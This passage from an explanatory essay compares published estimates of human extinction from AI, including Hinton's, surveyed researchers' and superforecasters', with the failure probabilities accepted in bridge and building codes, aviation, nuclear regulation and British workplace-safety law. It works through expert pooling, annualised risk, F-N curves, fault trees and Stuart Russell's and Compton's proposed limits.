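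No past invention has caused human extinction, so a simple count would put the risk from the next one at zero, which is too confident. Freitas-Groff uses a standard correction that works like adding one imaginary invention that caused half an extinction. If nine earlier inventions seemed threatening, the estimate for the next one is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5 percent, and if 99 did, it is 0.5 ÷ 100, or 0.5 percent. The result depends on which inventions count as threatening, and his own estimates for this class range from 0.61 to 6.33 percent over fifty years. Asteroids, supernovae, bioweapons and other suspected causes of extinction give a far lower average of about 0.005 percent, perhaps because most of them don't pursue goals.

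Critics call this "reference-class tennis", since each side can answer one comparison with another. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the method at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. His results are most alarming for people who think humanity's effect on other animals is the best guide. He offers the figures as starting points, and his reply is good enough for that purpose, but it doesn't settle which starting point to use. The sceptics and worried experts in the forecasting follow-up disagreed about that choice.

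### Two ways to average

Freitas-Groff also had to combine his classes. From the same evidence, an ordinary weighted average put the probability of extinction within fifty years at about 3.8 percent, while a geometric average put it at about 0.03 percent, less than a hundredth as much.

Pooling, or combining several people's probabilities into one, involves the same choice. If one expert says 50 percent and another says 1 percent, the ordinary average is 25.5 percent. The main alternative is the geometric mean of their odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 50 percent is odds of 1 and 1 percent is odds of 1/99. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

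√(1 × 1/99) ≈ 0.1005.

Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.1005 ÷ 1.1005, or about 9 percent. The method uses odds because geometric means of the probabilities don't add up to 100 percent. For these two experts, they would give 7 percent for doom and 70 percent for no doom.

The geometric rule is more sensitive than the ordinary average to estimates near 0 or 100 percent. If the second expert says 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the ordinary average falls only from 25.5 to 25.0 percent, but the geometric result falls from 9 to 1 percent. A single estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric result zero whatever everyone else said, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next most extreme value. The geometric rule can also favour pessimists. It combines estimates of 99.99 percent and 1 percent into 91 percent, while their ordinary average is 50.5 percent.

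*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average. It gives the example of someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 10 percent from one expert and 1 percent from another. The ordinary average is 5.5 percent and the geometric average is 3.2 percent. The ordinary average is right if one of the experts is correct and nobody can tell which. Suppose two foragers examine a mushroom, and one says it has a 50 percent chance of being deadly while the other says one in a billion. The geometric average puts the danger at about 1 in 32,000, but a sensible person who thinks either forager could be right wouldn't eat the mushroom.

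The main theoretical reason for using the geometric rule is that it gives the same answer whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose the experts at 50 and 1 percent learn something ten times as likely in a world heading for doom as in a safe one. The geometric answer is 50 percent in either order. The ordinary average is 50 percent if the experts update first, but 77 percent if they pool first. *Aggregating forecasts* cites Allard and colleagues for a theoretical argument in favour of the geometric rule and Satopää and colleagues for an empirical one.

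Defenders of the ordinary average can explain this difference. The worried expert had thought the news more likely, so it should also increase people's trust in that expert. Shifting the weights accordingly gives 77 percent in both cases. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on whether the experts hold rival theories, one of which is right, or each know part of the truth. Expert disagreement about AI seems closer to the first case, which favours the ordinary average. The empirical evidence for the geometric rule can come only from questions with known answers, and it may not apply to extinction.

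Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent lies between the two results for experts at 50 and 1 percent. This doesn't show that he used either rule, because a rough allowance for many people's opinions could easily produce a similar figure.

### Experts who have read each other's numbers

Agreement between experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. Suppose the starting estimate of a danger is 1 percent, and two experts each find evidence that raises it to 10 percent. In odds, each has moved from 1/99 to 1/9, an elevenfold increase. If their evidence is separate, somebody who knows both findings should multiply the odds by 11 twice:

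1/99 × 11 × 11 ≈ 1.22,

which is a probability of 55 percent. If both experts read the same paper, the answer is still 10 percent. Either way, they both report 10 percent, and a listener can't tell from the two figures which case it is. An average would give 10 percent in both cases, so it can understate what separate findings jointly show.

Expert estimates of AI risk are not fully independent. Carlsmith thanks Christiano, Hubinger, Grace, Soares and Yudkowsky, among others, for their input on his work, so anyone who averages his estimate with Christiano's and Hubinger's is combining estimates from people who had already influenced one another. He also says the people he talks to most about these issues are far from a random sample, since many are friends and colleagues who share his concern. He tried to allow for this in his figures but found it difficult.

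Sceptics can be just as dependent on one another. If many of them assume that AI will remain a tool, a hundred low estimates may amount to a single argument. Asking people for their estimates before they see anyone else's would help, but it can't remove the influence of years of reading the same work. Surveying 1,580 researchers reduces the effect of chance on the average, but if most of them rely on the same few arguments, an error in one could bias hundreds of answers in the same direction.

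## How engineering sets the failure probability it will accept

Engineers also work with quantities they can't know exactly, such as the heaviest load a beam will ever carry. They have traditionally allowed for this with a factor of safety, but two beams with the same factor can have very different chances of failing.

### From a factor of safety to a probability

Suppose the greatest load on a beam during its life averages 100 units, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures how far values typically differ from their average. The strength of such beams averages 150 units, with a standard deviation of 15, so the factor of safety is 1.5.

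A beam fails if its load exceeds its strength, and the average margin between the two is 50 units. If load and strength vary independently and both follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the margin is

√(10² + 15²) ≈ 18.03.

The average margin is therefore 50 ÷ 18.03 ≈ 2.77 standard deviations above zero. Engineers call this number the reliability index. On a bell curve, about 0.3 percent of values fall at least that far below the average, so about 1 beam in 360 would fail.

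If better steelmaking and better records of past loads halve both standard deviations, the index doubles to about 5.5 and the chance of failure drops to about 1 in 70 million, although the factor of safety is still 1.5. A beam with a larger factor of safety can also be more likely to fail. If the load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and the strength averages 200 with a standard deviation of 40, the factor of safety is 2 but the index is only 2. The chance of failure is then 2.3 percent, about eight times that of the first beam.

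Modern codes for bridges and buildings set targets for the index. The American bridge code, AASHTO LRFD, sets a target of 3.5 over a bridge's 75-year design life, or about a 1 in 4,300 chance that the load on a main member exceeds its strength. That averages about 1 in 320,000 a year. ASCE 7, the American standard for building loads, sets a target of 3.0 over 50 years, or about 1 in 740, for ordinary buildings where the failure would be gradual and stay local. For hospitals and other essential buildings where the failure would be sudden and spread, the target is 4.5, or about 1 in 290,000. Earthquakes have separate targets.

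Designers rarely calculate the index. Code writers choose multipliers that raise the loads and lower the strengths in a designer's calculation, so that a typical member meets the target. These multipliers are similar to a factor of safety, but the writers set them to produce a particular probability of failure.

### Aircraft

Aviation regulators limit how likely each dangerous failure of an aircraft's systems may be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised its requirements in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). That rule states the limits in words, such as "extremely improbable", and the FAA's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives their numerical values.

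| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

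The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10 percent of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that such accidents should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Checking that the combined risk from every hazard stayed below this limit proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

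(1/1,000,000 × 10%) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The one-in-a-billion limit is therefore based on a 1960s accident rate and two round numbers. If the regulators had assumed 1,000 possible failures, the limit would be one in ten billion. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed under it, together with other rules, have had an acceptable safety record. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European regulators plan to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

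The limit applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years flies 90 million hours in total. A failure with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour would have about a 9 percent chance of happening in that time. If each aircraft had 100 such types of failure, all exactly at the limit, the expected number of crashes would be about nine. Most types of failure must therefore be much rarer than the limit for the fleet to have a good safety record.

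The limit also leaves out many causes of crashes. It applies to equipment such as flight controls and electronics, while separate rules cover airframe strength. The FAA doesn't ask for the probability of pilot error because it doesn't think anyone can calculate it reliably. It says its figures are not targets for the overall accident rate.

Meeting the numerical limit is also not enough to get a design approved. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must normally show that no such failure would be catastrophic. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the FAA won't accept a calculation that puts its probability below one in a billion. But the FAA does allow for imprecise data, and may accept a result up to about three times the limit.

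### Nuclear reactors

For the first two decades of commercial nuclear power, American regulators had no method for calculating how likely a serious accident was. They made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required designs that could withstand them. The first full calculation of the risk from American reactors was published in 1975. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, several official bodies urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how it did so.

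In 1986 the NRC adopted the principle that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby, and it defined this with two limits. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

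Accidents kill roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer roughly 2 in 1,000. The NRC's limits are 0.1 percent of these rates, or about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer. The NRC judged 0.1 percent low enough that nobody living near a plant would have special reason to worry, and added that a somewhat higher risk wouldn't necessarily be significant.

A plant's engineers can't easily design for the cancer rate ten miles away, so the NRC also uses two benchmarks for the plant itself:

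- **Core damage**, in which the fuel overheats badly, should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.
- **Containment failure** should follow no more than one such accident in ten. The containment is the strong building that keeps radioactive material in.

American regulators use a core-damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which would allow about one core-damage accident a century across 100 reactors. If containment fails in one in ten of these accidents, the chance of a large release of radioactive material is about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Regulators now apply this figure to large early releases, which happen before people nearby can get to safety.

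The NRC originally suggested a limit of 1 in a million for a large release. Its staff spent years trying to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the two health limits it was meant to support, and the NRC let them stop.

A reactor does not have to meet these benchmarks to get a licence. In 1990 the NRC said the calculations were too uncertain for that, and that it would use the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough. The goals also leave out sabotage, because in 1983 the NRC saw no basis for measuring that risk.

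Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, gives calculated risk a larger role. Applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*. The accepted figure for a new kind of reactor may therefore depend partly on what the applicant proposes. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that applicants must also show that the plant has several layers of protection. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the NRC changed its earlier proposal on health objectives before it finished the rules.

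### Workers and neighbours

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 2001 and widely used in industry, sets limits on an individual's annual probability of death rather than on a machine's probability of failure.

| Annual risk of death | How HSE regards it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Unacceptable except for a few unusual groups |
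| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable if others impose the risk |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

Workers have a higher risk limit than people living beside a chemical plant because workers are paid for the job and can, at least in principle, leave it. People who choose a danger for themselves, such as astronauts, may accept far more risk. NASA's limit on the chance of killing the crew is 1 in 270 per mission, according to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer now at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about advanced AI.

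The engineer estimates that well-run American oil and gas companies routinely accept about a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a single death from any one hazard, roughly the average American's risk of dying in a car crash. In 1981 Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute also suggested 1 in 10,000 a year as the upper limit for nuclear power, because people normally accept risks that large in daily life. These figures agree with HSE's limit for the public, but they are not fully independent of it, because regulators and industry tend to judge new risks against the same everyday ones.

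The limits also differ between industries. A British document on nuclear risk, available from ONR, the nuclear regulator, says that some hazards are arguably easier to accept than others. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* says that the general framework also covers risks nobody can quantify, and that society may want to control threats it doesn't understand.

### As low as reasonably practicable

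A risk below the upper limit may still be unacceptable. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes a middle region in which a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For such a risk, an employer must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The test comes from a 1949 English court case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed.

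Suppose ten workers each face a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of death from a gas leak, and a second valve would cut this to 1 in 100,000 for 25 years. The valve would prevent

10 × 25 × (0.00005 − 0.00001) = 0.01 deaths

on average. If preventing a death is worth 2 million pounds, the valve is worth 20,000 pounds. An employer who could fit it for 30,000 should probably do so, because the cost is higher than the benefit but not grossly higher. If it costs 2 million, the employer can reasonably refuse. The original risk was well below the limit of 1 in 1,000 in both cases, so an employer who stopped at the limit would never have considered the valve.

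The rule is useful where no safe level is known. British law requires employers to reduce exposure to substances that cause cancer to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), according to HSE's *Workplace exposure limits*. The United States has long had a similar requirement for radiation, which regulators moved to drop in 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation*. Critics argue that such rules let regulators demand ever more spending on tiny risks.

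### Why larger accidents must be rarer

A limit on the risk to one person does not restrict how many people can die in the same accident. If a thousand neighbours each face a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death, then on average one of them could die every century, or all of them could die in a single accident once in 100,000 years.

Regulators can distinguish these cases with an F-N curve, a chart of how often accidents kill N or more people. They can draw a limit on the same chart and require the curve to stay below it. The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed an early version for reactors in 1967. It measured accidents by the amount of radioactive iodine they released instead of by deaths.

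HSE's guidance gives one point on such a limit, which is that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. The table illustrates two ways to extend the limit to larger accidents.

| Deaths in one accident | If ten times the deaths must be 10 times rarer | If ten times the deaths must be 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
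| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 a year | 1 in 500,000 a year |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 a year | 1 in 50 million a year |

The limits in the middle column give every death equal weight, since 50 deaths once in 5,000 years and 500 deaths once in 50,000 years both average one death a century. The limits in the right-hand column give more weight to a death in a large accident than to a death in a small one. The Netherlands has used a line this steep for chemical plants.

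There are some good reasons for the steeper line. A large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community that would otherwise have helped the survivors. It can also ruin public trust in an industry, a danger the NRC mentioned in 1986 even for accidents that harm nobody outside the plant. The rarer an accident is, the less anybody has learned from earlier ones, so a margin for error makes sense. The objection is that each death matters equally, whether people die together or separately. If a regulator prevents one accident with 100 deaths using money that could have prevented 200 separate deaths, more people die.

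Proposals from around 1980 show how much room this leaves. The NRC's advisory committee suggested a mild aversion to large accidents, with a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If this works as a power, as such coefficients usually do, an accident with 1,000 deaths counts as

1,000^1.2 ≈ 4,000.

Analysts at the company General Atomic offered two limits on eventual cancer deaths from accidents with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. One limit was 100 deaths and the other was 0.1, a thousandfold difference that came from policy rather than disagreement about how reactors fail.

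### Calculating the risk with a fault tree

Engineers cannot run a reactor for 10,000 years to see whether its core melts, so they estimate the probability with probabilistic risk assessment. They trace the combinations of failures that would cause an accident and calculate the probability of each. They often draw these combinations as a fault tree, which starts with the accident and works back to its causes. If several things must all fail to cause the accident, they multiply the probabilities. If any one of several combinations would cause it, they add the probabilities of those combinations, which is accurate enough when all of them are rare.

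A hypothetical reactor's core can overheat in two ways. In the first, outside power fails, which happens once in 20 years, and then both backup diesel generators fail to start, with a 2 percent chance each. In the second, a cooling pipe breaks, which happens once in 1,000 years, and then the emergency pump fails, with a 1 percent chance.

| Route to core damage | Calculation | Probability per year |
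|---|---|---|
| Power fails and both diesels fail | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Pipe breaks and emergency pump fails | 0.001 × 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Either route | 0.00002 + 0.00001 | About 1 in 33,000 |

The reactor's chance of core damage is about a third of the benchmark. If the containment fails in one in ten of these accidents, the chance of a large release is about 1 in 330,000 a year. Engineers can also use the tree to decide where to spend money. A third diesel generator would nearly remove the first route, while a perfect pump would remove only a third of the total risk.

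The calculation assumes that the two diesels fail independently. Suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that stops both, such as contaminated fuel or a flood like the one at Fukushima in 2011. The chance that both fail is then

(0.1 × 0.02) + (0.9 × 0.02)² ≈ 0.0023,

nearly six times the earlier figure. The total risk of core damage rises to about 1 in 8,000 a year, which misses the benchmark, although each diesel is exactly as reliable as before. Carlsmith's six steps towards an AI catastrophe raise the same problem, but a reactor's engineers can inspect the fuel tanks and move one diesel to higher ground.

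To account for shared causes, the FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent. A single failure must not be catastrophic, so two backups that one flood could disable would normally break the rule, even if the flood is very unlikely.

Hidden faults need a separate check. The former ExxonMobil engineer compares them to a flat spare tyre, which a driver may not notice until another tyre bursts. The FAA works through an invented aircraft system in which any of seven combinations of failures would cause a catastrophe. Their combined probability is about 2.2 in a billion per flight of two and a half hours, or about 0.9 in a billion per hour, which meets the limit.

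The design is still unacceptable. One part can fail without anyone noticing, at a rate of 4 in a million per hour, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. The chance that it has already failed can reach 0.4 percent, four times what the FAA allows for a hidden fault that leaves the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. Checking the part every 250 hours would meet that requirement. In another combination, the part that remains after a hidden fault fails about once in 50,000 hours, about twice the rate the FAA allows, so the designer would need a more reliable part or another backup.

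## The comparison worked out in the same units

Engineers state their limits per year or per flight hour, while the AI estimates cover a decade, a century or no stated period. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, made the best-known attempt to compare the two directly.

### Russell's argument

Russell gave his reasoning to the journalist Damian Whitworth in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He argued that if people accept a 1 in 10 million annual chance of a nuclear meltdown, they should accept only a 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion annual chance of extinction. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

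Russell's meltdown figure is much stricter than the limits regulators use. The American benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a thousand times higher. In Britain, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a nuclear plant's risk of causing death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell said there in February 2026 that European plants must stay below 1 in 10 million. Designers of some new reactors calculate core-damage probabilities well below 1 in a million, so his figure may be closer to what the best designs achieve on paper than to a legal maximum. He has also used a figure of 1 in a million, according to Summify's automatic summary of one of his podcast interviews.

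Russell's next step errs in the other direction. He makes extinction only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, although it would kill vastly more people. Suppose a severe meltdown eventually kills 8,000. Extinction would kill a million times as many, so a limit that gives every death equal weight would make it a million times rarer. Starting from the American benchmark, that comes to

1/10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/10,000,000,000,

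or 1 in 10 billion a year. That is ten times stricter than the strict end of Russell's range, even though it starts from a much looser limit on meltdowns. Someone who corrected only his meltdown figure and kept his gap of 10 to 100 would get a limit of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

His conclusion also implies that the risk from AI is 0.1 percent a year, a figure he didn't state. That is 100,000 times a limit of 1 in 100 million, or a million times a limit of 1 in a billion. It comes to about 3 percent over thirty years and 9.5 percent over a century, both below the 10 to 25 percent that Whitworth's article attributes to company heads.

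In New Delhi, Russell said that AI companies were "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Dividing 10 percent and 50 percent by 1 in 100 million gives exactly that range, so he seems to have compared a total probability with a yearly limit. That comparison is valid only if all of the risk falls within a single year.

### Converting the estimates to annual risks

If the risk is the same every year, a probability p over n years corresponds to an annual risk of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). For Hinton's 10 percent over thirty years, this is

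1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/30) ≈ 0.0035,

or 0.35 percent a year. His 20 percent over the same period is 0.74 percent a year, and the 10 percent over ten years that he endorsed on *Newsnight* is 1.05 percent.

The AI researchers' 2023 median of 5 percent, which includes permanent disempowerment, comes to about 0.051 percent a year over 100 years. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent by 2100, spread over the 78 years from 2022, is about 0.0049 percent a year, or about 1 in 20,000.

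The table shows how many times each estimate exceeds four possible limits. The limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are HSE's thresholds for unacceptable and broadly acceptable risks to a member of the public. The other two are the ends of Russell's range.

| Estimate | Annual risk | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in a million | Limit of 1 in 100 million | Limit of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
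| Hinton, 10% in 10 years | 1.05% | 105 | 10,500 | 1.05 million | 10.5 million |
| Hinton, 20% in 30 years | 0.74% | 74 | 7,400 | 740,000 | 7.4 million |
| Hinton, 10% in 30 years | 0.35% | 35 | 3,500 | 350,000 | 3.5 million |
| AI researchers, 5% in 100 years | 0.051% | 5 | 510 | 51,000 | 510,000 |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.0049% | 0.5 | 49 | 4,900 | 49,000 |

The comparison with HSE's limits needs the fewest assumptions, because it doesn't require deciding how much worse extinction is than a meltdown. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's annual risk of dying because of AI is at least as high as the annual risk of extinction.

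On that measure, the superforecasters' estimate is about half the highest risk that HSE lets others impose on the public, so by their figure AI would not exceed the limit that applies to a chemical plant. But their estimate is 49 times the broadly acceptable level, so the ALARP rule would require the people responsible to keep reducing the risk.

An individual's risk also includes disasters that kill many people but not everyone. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 percent, which leaves about 1.75 percent for catastrophes short of extinction. If each of those killed half of humanity, a person's chance of dying would be roughly

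0.38% + (0.5 × 1.75%) ≈ 1.26%

by 2100, or about 1 in 6,200 a year, which is above HSE's upper limit. If each killed only a tenth, the risk would be about 1 in 14,000 a year, which is below it. Even on the sceptics' numbers, then, AI is close to the level that regulators refuse to allow.

Russell's claim that AI exceeds his limits holds under all these estimates, although the size of the excess varies about 200-fold between the top and bottom rows. It also holds under a lower estimate, the median of 0.088 percent from the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters. That is about 1 in 89,000 a year, or 1,100 times his looser limit. To meet that limit from 2026 until 2100, the probability of extinction over the whole period would have to be below about 1 in 1.35 million. Someone could consistently believe it is that low, but they would need far more confidence than the typical superforecaster had.

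Aviation limits are harder to compare because they apply per flight hour, and a year has 8,766 hours. At the 1960s rate of one severe accident per million flight hours, someone who flew continuously for a year would have faced about a 0.9 percent risk of a severe accident, close to the 1.05 percent that Hinton called not unreasonable. Real passengers spend only a few hours a year in the air, while everyone alive would be exposed to an AI takeover all the time. Today's limit for each type of catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour, which comes to about 1 in 114,000 over a year of continuous flying. The superforecasters' estimate is nearly six times that.

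### A danger that may come only once

An annual average makes sense for a reactor, which runs in much the same way every year. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so its risk is close to zero now and could rise sharply when somebody builds it. The tournament forecasters' median estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100 differ, which shows that they expected the risk to change.

| Period | Superforecasters' average annual risk of extinction from AI | AI experts' average annual risk |
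|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

These rates are approximate, because the median forecaster may be a different person at each date. Still, the risk the superforecasters estimate after 2050 is more than 500 times the risk they estimate before 2030, so their average of 1 in 20,000 doesn't describe either period well. By their estimates, AI before 2030 would easily meet HSE's broadly acceptable level and almost meet Russell's figure for a meltdown. The superforecasters made these forecasts before ChatGPT came out, so they may well expect the danger sooner now.

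If the whole of a 10 percent risk falls in one year, that year's risk is about 28 times the average over thirty years. The same 10 percent risk averages 1.05 percent a year over a decade but only 0.105 percent a year over a century. Someone who is certain that there will be one dangerous transition, but has no idea when, would therefore report a lower annual risk than someone who knows the date, even though the total risk is the same.

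Freitas-Groff deals with this by separately estimating risks that recur every year, such as an asteroid impact, and risks attached to a single event, such as the invention of a new technology. The company heads' figures that Russell cites are of the second kind. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* he says that they put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 percent if they succeed in building superintelligence. Like the probability that a plane crashes if it takes off, this estimate needs no conversion to an annual rate, but it does need a separate estimate of whether they will build superintelligence.

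Russell has supplied one. He told Handelsblatt (2026), a German business newspaper, that his gut feeling was a 25 percent chance that the necessary breakthroughs would come before the AI investment bubble bursts. Combined with the company heads' figures, this gives

0.25 × 10% = 2.5% to 0.25 × 50% = 12.5%

for extinction by that route. The total would be higher, because he expects developers to get there eventually even if the bubble bursts. Calling AI systems too dangerous without mentioning the condition makes the figure sound as if it applied to the chatbots people use today.

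Russell compares superintelligence to a plane that the whole world boards and that never lands, so it would have to work perfectly forever. If he is right, there would be a risk at takeoff and a further risk every year afterwards. A yearly limit suits the continuing risk, but the takeoff needs a separate limit.

### The natural risk of extinction

Russell bases his limit on other extinction risks as well as on reactors. In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from "asteroids and so on", and suggested that people would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. This standard compares one cause of extinction with another, which avoids having to decide how many deaths a meltdown is equivalent to.

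Toby Ord estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that asteroids and comets have about a 1 in a million chance per century of destroying humanity's potential, or 1 in 100 million a year, which matches Russell's limit. But Ord put the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million a year, mostly because of supervolcanoes. If the background risk includes supervolcanoes, it is 100 times Russell's limit. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is then 3,500 to 7,400 times the natural risk, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is 49 times that risk.

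Humanity's age gives a check on these figures. Our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall pointed out in 2019 that this would be very surprising if the annual risk were high. At a constant natural risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting so long would be

(1 − 1/14,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.0000006,

or less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 it would be about 10 percent, so the true risk is probably lower than that. The superforecasters' figure for AI, 1 in 20,000 a year, is therefore above any plausible natural risk. Survival so far can't limit the risk from AI in the same way, because nobody has lived alongside a superintelligence.

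Russell told Handelsblatt that the acceptable risk of human extinction is probably "zero". When the interviewer objected that people don't demand zero risk from weapons, Russell accepted the point. Zero can't be a working limit, because natural risks already exceed it and no engineer could show that a machine meets it. His limit of 1 in 100 million is more useful, because a developer could at least in principle pass or fail it.

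### Extending the limit on large accidents

In theory, an F-N line that gives every death equal weight could run from HSE's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths, 1 in 5,000 a year, all the way to the eight billion people alive today:

1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹²,

or about 1 in 800 billion a year. Hinton's 10 percent over thirty years exceeds this limit almost three billion times over, and the superforecasters' estimate exceeds it 39 million times over. The steeper line gives roughly 1 in 100 billion billion.

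Regulators designed these lines for accidents with tens to thousands of deaths, and extending them a million times further is hard to justify. The flatter line's limit is about a millionth of Ord's figure for all natural causes combined, and the risk from asteroids alone is 8,000 times the limit. Nobody could demonstrate that any technology meets this limit. A technology exactly at the limit would be expected to last about 58 times the universe's age of roughly 14 billion years before causing extinction.

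There is also a mismatch in what the limit covers. HSE's criterion applies to one industrial site, and it implies an average of at most

50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 deaths a year.

The extended line therefore allows AI, which people use all over the world, no more expected deaths than a single factory. If AI had the combined allowance of 100,000 such sites, it could cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the limit on extinction risk would rise to 1 in 8 million a year. The superforecasters' estimate would still be about 390 times that limit. The number of sites is an invented example, and the limit would change in proportion to it.

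Other people think the line is too lenient because it counts only people alive now, while extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born. Anyone who values those future lives would want a stricter limit than the number of deaths implies, and the more they value them, the stricter the limit would be.

### The bomb and the colliders

Physicists have twice had to consider whether an experiment might destroy the world. Shortly before the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in 1945, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere, and if so whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the entire world. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* adds that Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, had already calculated that igniting the atmosphere was almost certainly impossible.

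Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, is often said to have set a numerical limit, but accounts of it disagree. Reaction's *AI must be killed off before it kills us* says that scientists calculated the risk to be less than three in a million. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, gives slightly less than 1 in 3 million, which is nine times smaller. The story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported Compton saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The 1 in 3 million figure is probably a copying error.

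Nobody is likely to have calculated such a probability. In a 1946 report, the physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller expressed the margin as a safety factor, the ratio of the energy that burning air would lose to the energy it would produce. They found that the losses always exceeded the gains, though the ratio fell to about 1.6 at temperatures far beyond what the bombs of the time could reach. As with a steel beam, nobody can convert this safety factor into a probability such as three in a million without knowing how uncertain the calculation was.

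The figure is still useful as a statement of what Compton would tolerate. It was a limit for one test, not a yearly rate, so it can be compared directly with estimates of the risk from a one-time transition to superintelligence. A 10 percent chance of extinction is about 33,000 times Compton's limit, and 0.38 percent is about 1,300 times. Compton was working in wartime on a weapon he thought the enemy might build first, which may have made him more willing to take risks than a regulator would be.

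The other case arose around 1999, when some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. The laboratory's reviewers rejected the possibility on theoretical grounds and pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Another group of physicists used similar evidence to put the risk below about 1 in 50 million.

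The physicist Adrian Kent argued in 2004 that a bound of this kind wasn't reassuring enough by itself. With about six billion people alive at the time, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone comes to

6,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

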